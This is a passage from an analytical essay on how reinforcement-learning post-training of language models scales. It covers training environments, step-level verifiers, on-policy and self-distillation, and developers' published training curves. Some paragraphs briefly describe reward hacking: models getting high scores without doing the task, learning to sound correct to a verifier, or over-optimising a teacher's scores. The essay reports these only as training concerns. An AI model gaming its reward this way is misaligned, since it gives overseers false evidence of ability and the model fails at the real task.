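Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company, Mechanize, builds environments, expected much more from better ones. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they argued that developers had so far trained models on a small number of narrow tasks, and that training on thousands of varied environments would produce a leap in general ability like the one that came with GPT‑3. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1's roughly 600,000 mathematics problems would take a person six years of continuous work, at five minutes per problem. Raising RL compute to the level of frontier pre-training, with the same number of rollouts per task and passes through the data, would by their estimate require tasks amounting to about 6,000 years of work. They proposed existing software as one source of tasks. Models would learn to reproduce a program, and their version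 would be checked against the original.

Ryan Greenblatt responded to a version of this view in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). In that version, companies had increased RL compute but used it on very poor environments, so progress would rise well above trend once they obtained good ones.

Greenblatt agrees that better environments will matter a great deal, but he doubts they will cause a jump above the trend. He thinks companies were already improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, and that this produced a substantial part of the progress in that period. The trend therefore already includes such improvements and needs more of them to continue. He argues that steady trends in AI are the sum of many advances, each of which seems to the people working on it as if it should break the trend.

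One objection was that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously. He replied that the people and money would come from other work that was nearly as productive. He admitted that environments might be a far better use of resources than anything else, but he saw little public evidence for that. Others suggested that AI systems would soon build environments themselves. He expected this to help gradually, because models could help with mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. If companies had simply been mishandling their largest runs, he thought fixing them would be unlikely to increase effective compute more than fourfold, which he equated with about half a year of progress.

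Later accounts from developers and their suppliers support one premise of the view he rejects, that many environments were bad. A researcher told Barber and Denain that people commonly used AI to throw together buggy copies of websites that were useless for training. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, and said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

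But the same interviews make a sudden improvement look unlikely. The main bottleneck was keeping quality high while producing more, which depends on finding and managing many contractors and checking their work. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Greenblatt had estimated that a large company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than that over a year. At those prices, $1 billion spent only on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them, but a company would have to build up that supply over time.

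Automated generation of environments has improved too. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues found that language models could not reliably build good environments without human help. By October 2026, He and colleagues could generate one for about $4, and when half of the environments were generated, each generated one was worth about 0.7 of a real one. Results were clearly worse than with real environments alone only when generated ones outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. The number of environments is therefore becoming less of a problem, at least for small models. In *Echoverse*, a 2026 Microsoft Research report, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues similarly say that the bottleneck is now what each environment contains, rather than how many there are. This evidence fits Greenblatt's expectation of gradual improvement better than it fits a jump.

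His argument is hard to test, however, because almost any improvement in environments can be described afterwards as part of the trend. It is hard to say what, short of a very large jump, would have proved him wrong. Companies also rarely change one thing at a time. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said that it had both greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and made the environments more diverse (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*), and nobody outside Meta can separate the two effects.

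Greenblatt's argument is also compatible with Denain's, because it concerns progress over time, which can stay steady while the returns to compute rise or fall. If better environments did drive much of the progress from late 2024 onwards, developers had already moved beyond the recipe behind the o1 chart, as Denain claims.

### Steeper curves and new subjects

New tasks can also extend RL to areas where developers have hardly tried it, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Gains there are easy to mistake for a steeper curve in mathematics and programming. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute raises a model's mathematics score from 90% to 92% and its score on office tasks, which no one had trained models on before, from 10% to 50%. The average rises by 21 percentage points, and someone who compared that rise with the o1 line might conclude that RL had become more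 effective, even though the mathematics curve had nearly flattened and the office curve was still in its early climb.

Zeng and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not yet had RL for reasoning, in separate runs with the same setup, one on their 400 environments and one on about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The run on the varied environments scored about 2 points higher on average and did better on programming and logic. On AIME, the exam that OpenAI used for its chart, the two runs were about level, and the best score with the varied environments was only about a point higher. Variety therefore added little on AIME to what a good set of mathematics problems already provided.

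Developers also seem to be shifting their spending towards new subjects. Coding remained a major source of demand in Barber and Denain's interviews, but the interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks, and one thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. First gains in the new subjects would count against Ord's expectation that cheap improvements from RL are nearly over, but they would not change his slope for AIME.

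## Whether richer feedback removes the information limit

Ord's structural case depends on a limit of one bit of information per rollout, which better algorithms and tasks do not lift. If that limit applies only to RL that scores the final result, a developer could escape it by giving the model more detailed feedback on each attempt. The o1 line would then be a poor guide to later training recipes.

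Researchers have tried several ways of doing this. The table shows how many separate scores each one gives for a 10,000-token rollout with 50 reasoning steps.

| Feedback | Scores per rollout | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | An automatic check |
| Step-level rewards | 50 | A learned verifier (a model trained to judge reasoning) |
| On-policy distillation | 10,000 | A teacher model |
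| Self-distillation | 10,000 | The model itself, after it sees an error message or a solution |

More scores don't guarantee more learning, because they can be wrong, repeat one another or reward something other than correct answers.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a learned verifier that estimates how likely each step is to be correct, given the steps before it. If a solution goes wrong at step 30, a good verifier gives the first 29 steps high scores, so the update can focus on the error instead of penalizing every step equally. Learned verifiers that score only the finished answer still give one score per rollout, so they help mainly where no automatic check exists.

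The verifier need not be stronger than the model in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a method called PRIME that derives its scores from pass-or-fail results and the model's own rollouts. A frontier developer could use this method, but the verifier's only information about what is correct comes from those pass-or-fail results. It pools the results of many rollouts to estimate which steps lead to success, so it may make better use of that information but can't add to it.

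The textbook also warns that a verifier may reward steps that only look plausible. The model can then learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A check that compares the final answer with the known one is much harder to exploit.

Richer feedback can also require more compute. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), scoring a finished answer takes a single pass through the verifier, which uses much less compute than writing the answer, but scoring the steps may take several passes or a tree search.

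Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, included the verifier in the compute budget. They divided the total into writing rollouts, updating the model and scoring:

$$C_{total} = C_{search} + C_{learning} + C_{reward}$$

In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on mathematics using several kinds of reward. With the best settings for each, training on step scores from a 7-billion-parameter verifier led to 71.4% of 500 test problems being solved, compared with 70.8% for training on pass-or-fail results. The difference is three problems, which is well within chance. The design should have favoured step scores, because the algorithm compared only two rollouts per problem, and a pass-or-fail check gives both the same result at least half the time.

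In their accounting, compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, so the verifier used 2.3 times as much compute to read a rollout as the smaller model used to write it. Updates took about 72% of the compute with pass-or-fail rewards and 44% with step scores. Adding the verifier's compute to an otherwise unchanged run lowers the updates' share by almost exactly that much, which implies that the verifier used about 40% of the total.

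Wilhelm and Kao did not measure whether step scores change the slope, because their budgets differed only by a factor of about two. They also found no clear sign of a shift. A better verifier might do more, but at the frontier it would probably have to be a large model itself.

### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a rollout, as in RL. A stronger teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The token's score is

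$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token y_t, given the problem x and the text so far. If the student gives a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.9, and training makes that token much less likely in that context. If the teacher gives it 60% instead, the score is +0.18.

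Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) directly compares distillation with RL. The lab used RL to train Qwen3-8B-Base, Alibaba's open 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The teacher had taken 70 RL steps to reach its AIME score, and the copy matched that score in under 10 steps. The copy could also learn from shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so the lab estimates that distillation needed 50–100x less compute overall.

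In another test, the student practised on a single mathematics problem and roughly matched the teacher on AIME after 20 steps and 5,120 graded rollouts. RL on one problem often just makes a model memorise the answer, but here the student evidently learned a good deal about how to reason in general from the teacher's scores.

Ord is therefore right that changing a model with pass-or-fail feedback takes a great deal of compute. Thinking Machines Lab argues that RL spends most of its compute searching for strategies that work, and that distillation needs little because the teacher model has already done the search. A developer with no stronger model to copy must do that search first. If RL takes 100 units of compute, distilling the result into a fresh copy adds one or two more.

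The same objection applies to figures that Thinking Machines Lab takes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Starting from 55.0% on AIME, RL raised a model's score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. That saving in compute is very useful to anyone making a small model, but the teacher must already have the skill. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has abilities the student has not met in training and the two models reason in compatible ways.

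Both comparisons describe a large shift, 10-fold in one and 50–100-fold in the other, but they don't measure the slope because each compares the compute needed to reach roughly one level of performance.

Distillation doesn't seem to raise the ceiling for a model that learns from an RL-trained copy of itself. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs, using models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the student's best score was within half a point of what RL achieved directly, at all five sizes.

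They also found that a model can over-optimise a teacher's scores. In some runs, accuracy on held-out problems began to fall while the teacher's scores kept rising. Becoming more like the teacher does not always mean solving more problems, although Thinking Machines Lab is right to call this kind of reward "unhackable" in the sense that a student that matches the teacher must behave as the teacher would.

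### Using a smaller model as the teacher

A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, but it can use weaker ones as teachers. Bao and colleagues found that the student's best score exceeded the teacher's in every pair where the teacher was smaller. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size, which was about what direct RL achieved. The researchers also tried chains in which each student became the teacher of a larger one, but every chain ended below the result of learning directly from the smallest teacher.

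A cleverer approach is to copy only what RL changed in the small model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives each token in the large model's rollout the score

$$r_t = \log \pi_{after}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{before}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where both probabilities come from the small model, after and before its RL. A token that RL made more likely gets a positive score, even if the small model would still rarely write it. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and transferred the change to one with 7 billion. The result beat direct RL on the larger model with the same number of RL steps, and it took less time. The transfer itself needed only about four hours on eight chips.

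*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar contrast between small models, and presents it as a way to train frontier models, which have no larger teacher. Bao and colleagues also tested this kind of score, and found that it beat plain distillation mainly when the teacher was smaller than the student.

This looks like the most useful of the distillation methods for a frontier developer. It saves compute by searching with a smaller model. If compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, a rollout from the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth as much compute as one of the same length from the larger model. This constant factor should shift the training curve without changing its slope, though the experiments compared the methods at similar numbers of steps and did not establish this. The method may also have a lower performance ceiling, because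 a small model can find only strategies that it sometimes manages to carry out. Problems that only the large model can solve would still require RL on the large model.

### Learning from error messages

Self-distillation needs no other model. When a program fails, the environment often returns details about the error along with the failing result. For example, it may report that line 73 divided by zero and which input caused it, but ordinary RL discards these details.

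*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a method called SDPO that uses this text. The model first writes a program, and the environment runs it. The model then rereads its program with the error message in the prompt, along with a correct program if another rollout in the group produced one. During the reread it only recalculates the probability of each token it wrote. Training then moves the model towards giving those probabilities without the added text in its prompt. The reread adds little compute, because a model can read a whole rollout at once but must write it one token at a time.

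On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. After 60 steps, SDPO had reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct programs alone and 48.3% with both. Its advantage over GRPO was greater for larger models, which is encouraging for frontier models.

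However, the model had trained on the same 131 problems, as the researchers had held back only half of the tests for each one. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems reserved for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
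|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had taught the models to solve the training problems and little that carried over to others. Even on the training problems, its lead with the Qwen models was temporary. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, twice as long as the original comparison had lasted. (With OLMo, an open model from another developer, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems.)

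On the Qwen models, SDPO's fourfold compute saving applied to reaching early scores. Its scores then levelled off sooner, so its slope became shallower rather than steeper. However, the training set had only about 65 problems, and detailed feedback may encourage more memorising when a model sees the same few problems repeatedly. The re-test refutes the claim of better general coding ability, but it doesn't show how SDPO would do on tens of thousands of problems.

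Results on science questions and tool use were more mixed. For these tasks, Hübotter and colleagues had separated training from test questions, and they reported an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. In the re-test, the averages were about equal, at 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. SDPO scored clearly higher than GRPO in chemistry but clearly lower in tool use. Training with SDPO on any one of the four sciences lowered the average score in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

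To find the reason, Adhinarta and colleagues also measured how closely each method's update matched the direction that would raise the score on new problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (the same). For Qwen3-8B, GRPO's update scored +0.12 and SDPO's −0.17. SDPO's updates were nearly identical from one run to the next, while GRPO's varied a great deal. For this model, detailed feedback gave the clear signal its supporters promised, but that signal pointed away from improvement on new problems.

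GRPO improved more on new problems than SDPO did, even though GRPO supplied only one score per rollout and SDPO supplied thousands. This weakens any argument based only on the number of bits in the feedback.

### When the model sees the solution

A related method, on-policy self-distillation, puts a full worked solution in the prompt for the reread. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five reasoning models, and all five got worse on a set of three mathematics competitions. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%.

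The grading method did not cause the problem. The same small model's score rose to 39.2% when a larger teacher graded it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the larger teacher saw the solution.

Kaur and colleagues trace the damage to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a reasoning model uses when it starts to check or correct itself. A model that is shown the solution has little need to check itself, so it gives these words a low probability, and training makes them rarer. The trained model wrote shorter answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, it did as well as before or better, but with 32,000 or more it did no better and often did worse. The method removed much of the benefit of thinking for longer, which is a large part of what RL gave o1.

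Showing only the final answer did less harm. But *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that one reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse whether the reread included a full solution, only the answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem.

Adhinarta and colleagues did find small gains from this method when they turned off the student's long reasoning during training. Qwen3-8B rose from 63.1% to 65.0% on the same competitions when tested with long reasoning. But it also reached 65.3% with no solution in the prompt and 65.1% with the solution to a different problem. The solution therefore contributed nothing, and the gain is not evidence that richer feedback makes RL more efficient.

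### Criticism in words

A model can also revise its work after criticism and learn from the revision. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have a judge write a critique of each first attempt. The model tries again with the critique, and training then makes it more likely to give the improved answer on its first attempt, without a critique.

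How revisions are scored affects whether the model learns from them. Suppose the model's first attempts are right 25% of the time and its revisions are always right. GRPO would normally subtract the revisions' average score from each revision's score, leaving zero every time, so the model would learn nothing from a perfect set of corrections. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts, so each revision counts for +0.75 (1 − 0.25).

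The model also learns to predict the critique itself, so it can learn even when an attempt fails. Both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. The reported gains are in performance, not compute, and they don't show whether the training curve shifted or its slope or ceiling changed. Each problem also needs a critique and a second attempt, so training on the same number of problems takes more compute than with GRPO.

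Song and colleagues propose using critiques partly because distillation cannot be applied to frontier models. Spotting an error is often easier than avoiding it, so a useful judge could be weaker than the model it criticises. Compilers, test suites and users already produce this kind of feedback. But a language model used as a judge can be wrong or exploited, just as a step verifier can.

### Whether the saving could grow with compute

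In theory, token-level feedback could make the curve steeper, because a teacher that scores every token gives more scores as rollouts lengthen, whereas a pass-or-fail check still gives one per rollout. If those scores stayed equally useful, the advantage over pass-or-fail feedback would grow tenfold as rollouts went from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, and longer rollouts would no longer reduce the slope. With rollouts that lengthen steadily, as DeepSeek's did, that could at most double the slope.

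It is unknown whether the scores stay equally useful. Bao and colleagues measured how accuracy in distillation changed with the student model's distance from its starting point, not with compute. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line at first, then levelled off in some runs and fell in others.

Settling the question would take runs at several compute budgets, with rollouts that grow longer as the budget rises. Short runs would not be enough. Even for ordinary RL in mathematics, the forecasts by Cheng and colleagues were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, which is less than a third of a tenfold step on a log scale. Anyone who stopped at 80 steps would also have mistaken SDPO's early lead for a lasting one. The budget would have to include any RL that produced the teacher, which accounted for about 98% or more of the compute in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment.

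## What later and larger training runs show

Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a frontier model, so they must rely on developers' published charts and announcements. OpenAI's chart for o3 is the best evidence for Ord's view.

### The line from o1 to o3

The o3 chart plots scores on another version of AIME. It covers three tenfold increases in compute for o1 and one more for o3. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 26% to 88%, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. That is between the 15 points he assumes and the 16.5 on the first o1 chart.

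Ord found that a single slope fits both o1 and o3, which counts against the view that o1's recipe was immature. A recipe three times as efficient would have put o3 about 8 points above o1's line, and one with twice the slope would have produced a widening gap. Epoch AI notes that o3 came out only four months after o1, but OpenAI had seen how o1 turned out and could fix whatever had gone wrong.

The chart is a weaker test than it looks, though, because o3's part of it lies so close to 100%. On an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%, the score S follows

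$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = a + b\log_{10} C$$

The two readings from the first o1 chart, 33% and 66%, give a slope of b = 0.69. With that slope, a curve starting at 26% reaches 73% after three tenfold steps and 85% after the fourth. If o3 had taken over at 73% with b twice as large, it would have reached about 92% after the fourth step. Ord reads 88% from the chart, which is halfway between 85% and 92%, so an error of three or four points in that reading could make either slope fit better.

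Outsiders also don't know what else changed between o1 and o3. Epoch AI points out that the presenters explained nothing beyond what the graph shows, and says that new data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models up to then. If o3 had a better recipe or a better base model, the straight line combines their effect with that of compute. Gains from the o1 recipe might have levelled off, with OpenAI's improvements just making up the loss, in which case compute alone raises scores less than Ord thinks. But OpenAI may also have used part of the tenfold increase in compute on subjects other than mathematics, which would make the AIME line too shallow.

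### Fewer tokens for the same score

OpenAI has also published charts of scores against the number of tokens a model uses to answer. Ord finds from one of them that o3 needs about a third of o1's tokens for the same score. Since o3 had ten times as much RL compute, a tenfold increase in RL improved scores about as much as a threefold increase in thinking, just as the o1 charts suggest. GPT‑5 in turn matches o3's scores with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

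The GPT‑5 comparison usefully goes beyond mathematics, but it adds little evidence about the slope because Ord doesn't know how much RL compute GPT‑5 had. He writes that the threefold saving in tokens would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. On a logarithmic scale, that saving is 0.48 of a tenfold step, so a different increase in RL compute would imply quite a different exchange rate between RL compute and tokens.

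| GPT‑5's RL compute relative to o3's (assumed) | Tenfold steps of RL that match one tenfold step of thinking |
|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 |
| 10x | 2.1 |
| 30x | 3.1 |

Only the middle row agrees with the o1 charts. If OpenAI trained GPT‑5 with three times o3's RL compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute had come to improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. A better base model or a reward that penalises long answers could also have produced some of the saving.

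Other leading developers' models are about as good as OpenAI's, and Ord infers from this that none of those developers is scaling notably better. The inference is weak, because two companies whose scaling curves have different slopes can reach the same score if they spend different amounts or start from different base models.

GPT‑5 came out in August 2025, so all of this evidence predates the period when Denain's argument would lead us to expect the largest change.

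### Training curves from 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April announcement of the first Muse model, plots success against the number of RL steps. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both rise in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and accuracy on held-out tasks also rises smoothly. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning.

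The shape of OpenAI's 2024 curve therefore reappeared at another company, but the slopes cannot be compared. Meta's training problems and held-out tasks differ from the exam on OpenAI's chart, and gaining 10 points may be much harder on one set of problems than on another. Meta also measured training in steps rather than compute, and the compute per step depends on how much the model writes. If rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, the line against compute is only half as steep as the line against steps.

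Meta trained Muse Spark to answer correctly, with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. It then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, before writing more again and reaching higher scores. If the training rollouts went through the same stages, each training step used less compute in the middle of the run than before or after. A line that is straight when plotted against training steps would then bend when plotted against compute.

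These stages fit the structural argument that the slope is shallow partly because rollouts get longer during training. Meta's penalty removed a lot of surplus text without reducing the model's ability. But the next gains came with longer reasoning, so any steepening from the shorter rollouts was probably temporary.

Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, is closer to OpenAI's chart because it plots AIME scores during training. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them per token. It had not trained on worked chains of reasoning before RL. Microsoft AI reports gains that are linear in the logarithm of training over thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

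The team first capped rollouts at 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap in stages to 128,000. For each problem, the model wrote 16 rollouts and continued to the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% of the first 16 had succeeded. The team penalized length more on easy problems than on hard ones, and dropped the penalty in the last stage.

The curve still doesn't give the slope of any single recipe, because the team changed the algorithm, and even the base model, along the way. When a run collapsed or a newer base model became available, they took about a million successful solutions from the RL run so far, trained a base model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. (Microsoft AI calls this self-distillation, but it has little in common with methods like SDPO, which grade a model's tokens.)

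A straight line through all those changes can support either side. It shows that a developer can keep a long run improving by improving the training recipe, which is Denain's practical point. But if the line stayed straight only because of new base models and better algorithms, each version's curve would have flattened without them. The measured slope would then already include the kind of progress that Denain expects to steepen it.

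### Successive models with the same base

Comparisons are cleaner when the base model stays the same, as in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor, kept the base model of Composer 1 and scaled RL 20-fold, until post-training had used more compute than pre-training. It reports that scores on an internal set of real coding problems kept rising, most on the hard ones.

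By Ord's arithmetic, another tenfold increase from that point would multiply total training compute by at least 5.5. Cursor had therefore reached the region where he expected RL scaling to become unattractive, but it scaled up training again for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, and also used harder environments and new learning methods. Like the previous version, Composer 2.5 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that builds on an open model doesn't have to pay for the original pre-training, so RL makes up much more of its own training costs, which gives it a strong incentive to find an efficient recipe.

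*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from Cognition. Cognition kept the base model of SWE-1.5, refined the RL recipe, added many more environments and made about a hundred times as much compute available. An early checkpoint scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. Cerebras, whose chips run the model, reports 50.4% for the finished SWE-1.6 and 40.1% for SWE-1.5, so the 11% probably means percentage points.

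If the finished model used the whole hundredfold increase in compute, it gained about 5 points per tenfold step. Compute alone presumably brought less, since that figure includes whatever the new recipe and environments contributed. The case shows that a better recipe, more environments and far more compute can together bring a fairly modest gain. The o1 line rose three times as much per step, but on a mathematics exam, and Khatri and colleagues found that programming scores followed a much shallower curve than mathematics scores even within one run. The difference therefore doesn't show that Cognition's recipe was worse than OpenAI's.

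The gains again came with longer rollouts. Baronio and colleagues found that after the extra training, the checkpoint thought for longer and took more turns on hard problems, which helped its scores, but it also overthought and checked its work excessively.

### How the base model changes the slope

Better pre-training could make an RL curve steeper without any progress in RL itself. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They used chess, where small models are good enough for such experiments to need little compute. They pre-trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of analysis, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

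Their RL runs were too short to level off, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. Its slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. With the same algorithm and puzzles, a model pre-trained on more games therefore gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Cursor likewise reports from its work on Composer 2 that lower prediction error after pre-training leads to better performance after RL.

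Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a given budget between pre-training and RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because further pre-training helped less and less. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's view that RL scales far worse than pre-training. However, the comparison favours RL, because the test used the same kind of puzzle that the models practised during RL, while pre-training covered whole games.

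The size of the base model matters too. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model failed, and fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

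N is the number of parameters, C is RL compute, and E(N) sets the starting level. The learning efficiency, k, describes how fast failures disappear. At k = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes 21% of the remaining failures.

Larger models had a higher efficiency, k, but the gains shrank with size. By the formula, a model with N_0 parameters has half the maximum efficiency, one three times as large has 75%, and one nine times as large has 90%. Tan and colleagues saw k level off beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because each step took less compute, so it could take more steps.

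A higher k need not mean a much steeper line on a chart like OpenAI's. Suppose a small model fails 80% of the problems and has a k of 0.05, while a larger one fails 50% and has a k of 0.1. A tenfold increase in compute brings the small model down to 71% failures, a gain of about 9 points, and the larger one to 40%, a gain of about 10. The larger model removes failures at twice the rate but has fewer left to remove. (In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the larger model also had a higher ceiling but not a higher exponent.)

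These results make the OpenAI comparison harder to interpret. If o3 or GPT‑5 had a better base model than o1, its RL curve should have been somewhat steeper even with the same RL recipe. Ord finds no clear sign of that. If later models do have steeper curves, the improvement may come from pre-training.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable

Because the base model has so much influence, researchers have asked whether RL adds abilities at all or only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. If RL only reweights existing strategies, its gains have a ceiling, because no RL recipe can teach a model to solve a problem for which it has no workable strategy.

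Cheng and colleagues, who derived the S-curve from a model's choice among strategies, describe two opposing findings. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL improved results when a model had a few attempts at each problem, but that with many attempts the RL-trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that prolonged RL widened the range of problems a model could solve.

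Both findings rest on pass@k, the general form of pass@16. When k is large, pass@k depends mostly on problems that the model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 40% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to one in 200, that chance becomes 99%, although pass@1 rises by less than half a percentage point. If RL instead makes the strategy needed to solve the problem rarer, the chance falls towards zero.

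Cheng and colleagues got both results when they applied RL to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before training, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, which agrees with *ProRL*. On the 2025 AIME, pass@1024 rose for one model and fell for the other, although both had trained on the same problems.

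To see what RL had changed, the researchers sorted the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by their basic approach. In samples of equal size, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. However, 12.7% of the solutions after RL used an approach that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches may not be new to the model, because one that the base model uses 2% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 72% of the time.

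Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues mention research in which the comparison changed when graders checked the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Shen and colleagues studied RL on chess puzzles, where researchers can check each move of a solution. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. In their larger models, pass@1 rose during RL while pass@16 stayed almost flat. Meta's rising pass@16 doesn't contradict this, because Meta measured it on the training problems.

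Reweighting can therefore explain most of these results, including some that look like new abilities. Better recipes can still help, because a base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has the ability only in theory. A recipe with more rollouts or worked solutions, such as CoScale-RL, can raise the highest performance the model reaches in practice.

### What carries over to other subjects

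Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but on many other tasks the same training problems improved one of the two models, Qwen and Gemma, and made the other worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but not its performance on every other task.

Their theory explains why a model can get worse at a task it was never trained on. RL makes strategies that work on the training problems more common, and this shift carries over to other problems the model treats as similar. The score on another task improves if those strategies suit it, and falls if the task needs a strategy that training has made rare.

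When Microsoft AI trained a model for software engineering and tool use, including STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) problems made the run more stable and improved performance on the software and tool tasks. Training on the software and tool tasks neither helped nor harmed the model's STEM scores.

This supports Denain's point that spreading RL across subjects makes an AIME chart look worse, since on this evidence compute used on software tasks would not raise the AIME score.

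### How far a fitted curve can forecast

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well early results predict later ones. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs with the Qwen model, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the lines and S-curves fitted about equally well and were often almost indistinguishable.

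The runs then diverged. The run with only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also included programming problems began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average across subjects, but much less so for programming and planning.

The two runs had the same base model and algorithm and mostly the same problems, yet one flattened and the other did not within a doubling of compute. OpenAI's charts cover a much wider range, so they are better evidence of the overall shape, but the curve could still bend just beyond the last point. The same is true of the straight lines Meta and Microsoft AI reported in 2026.
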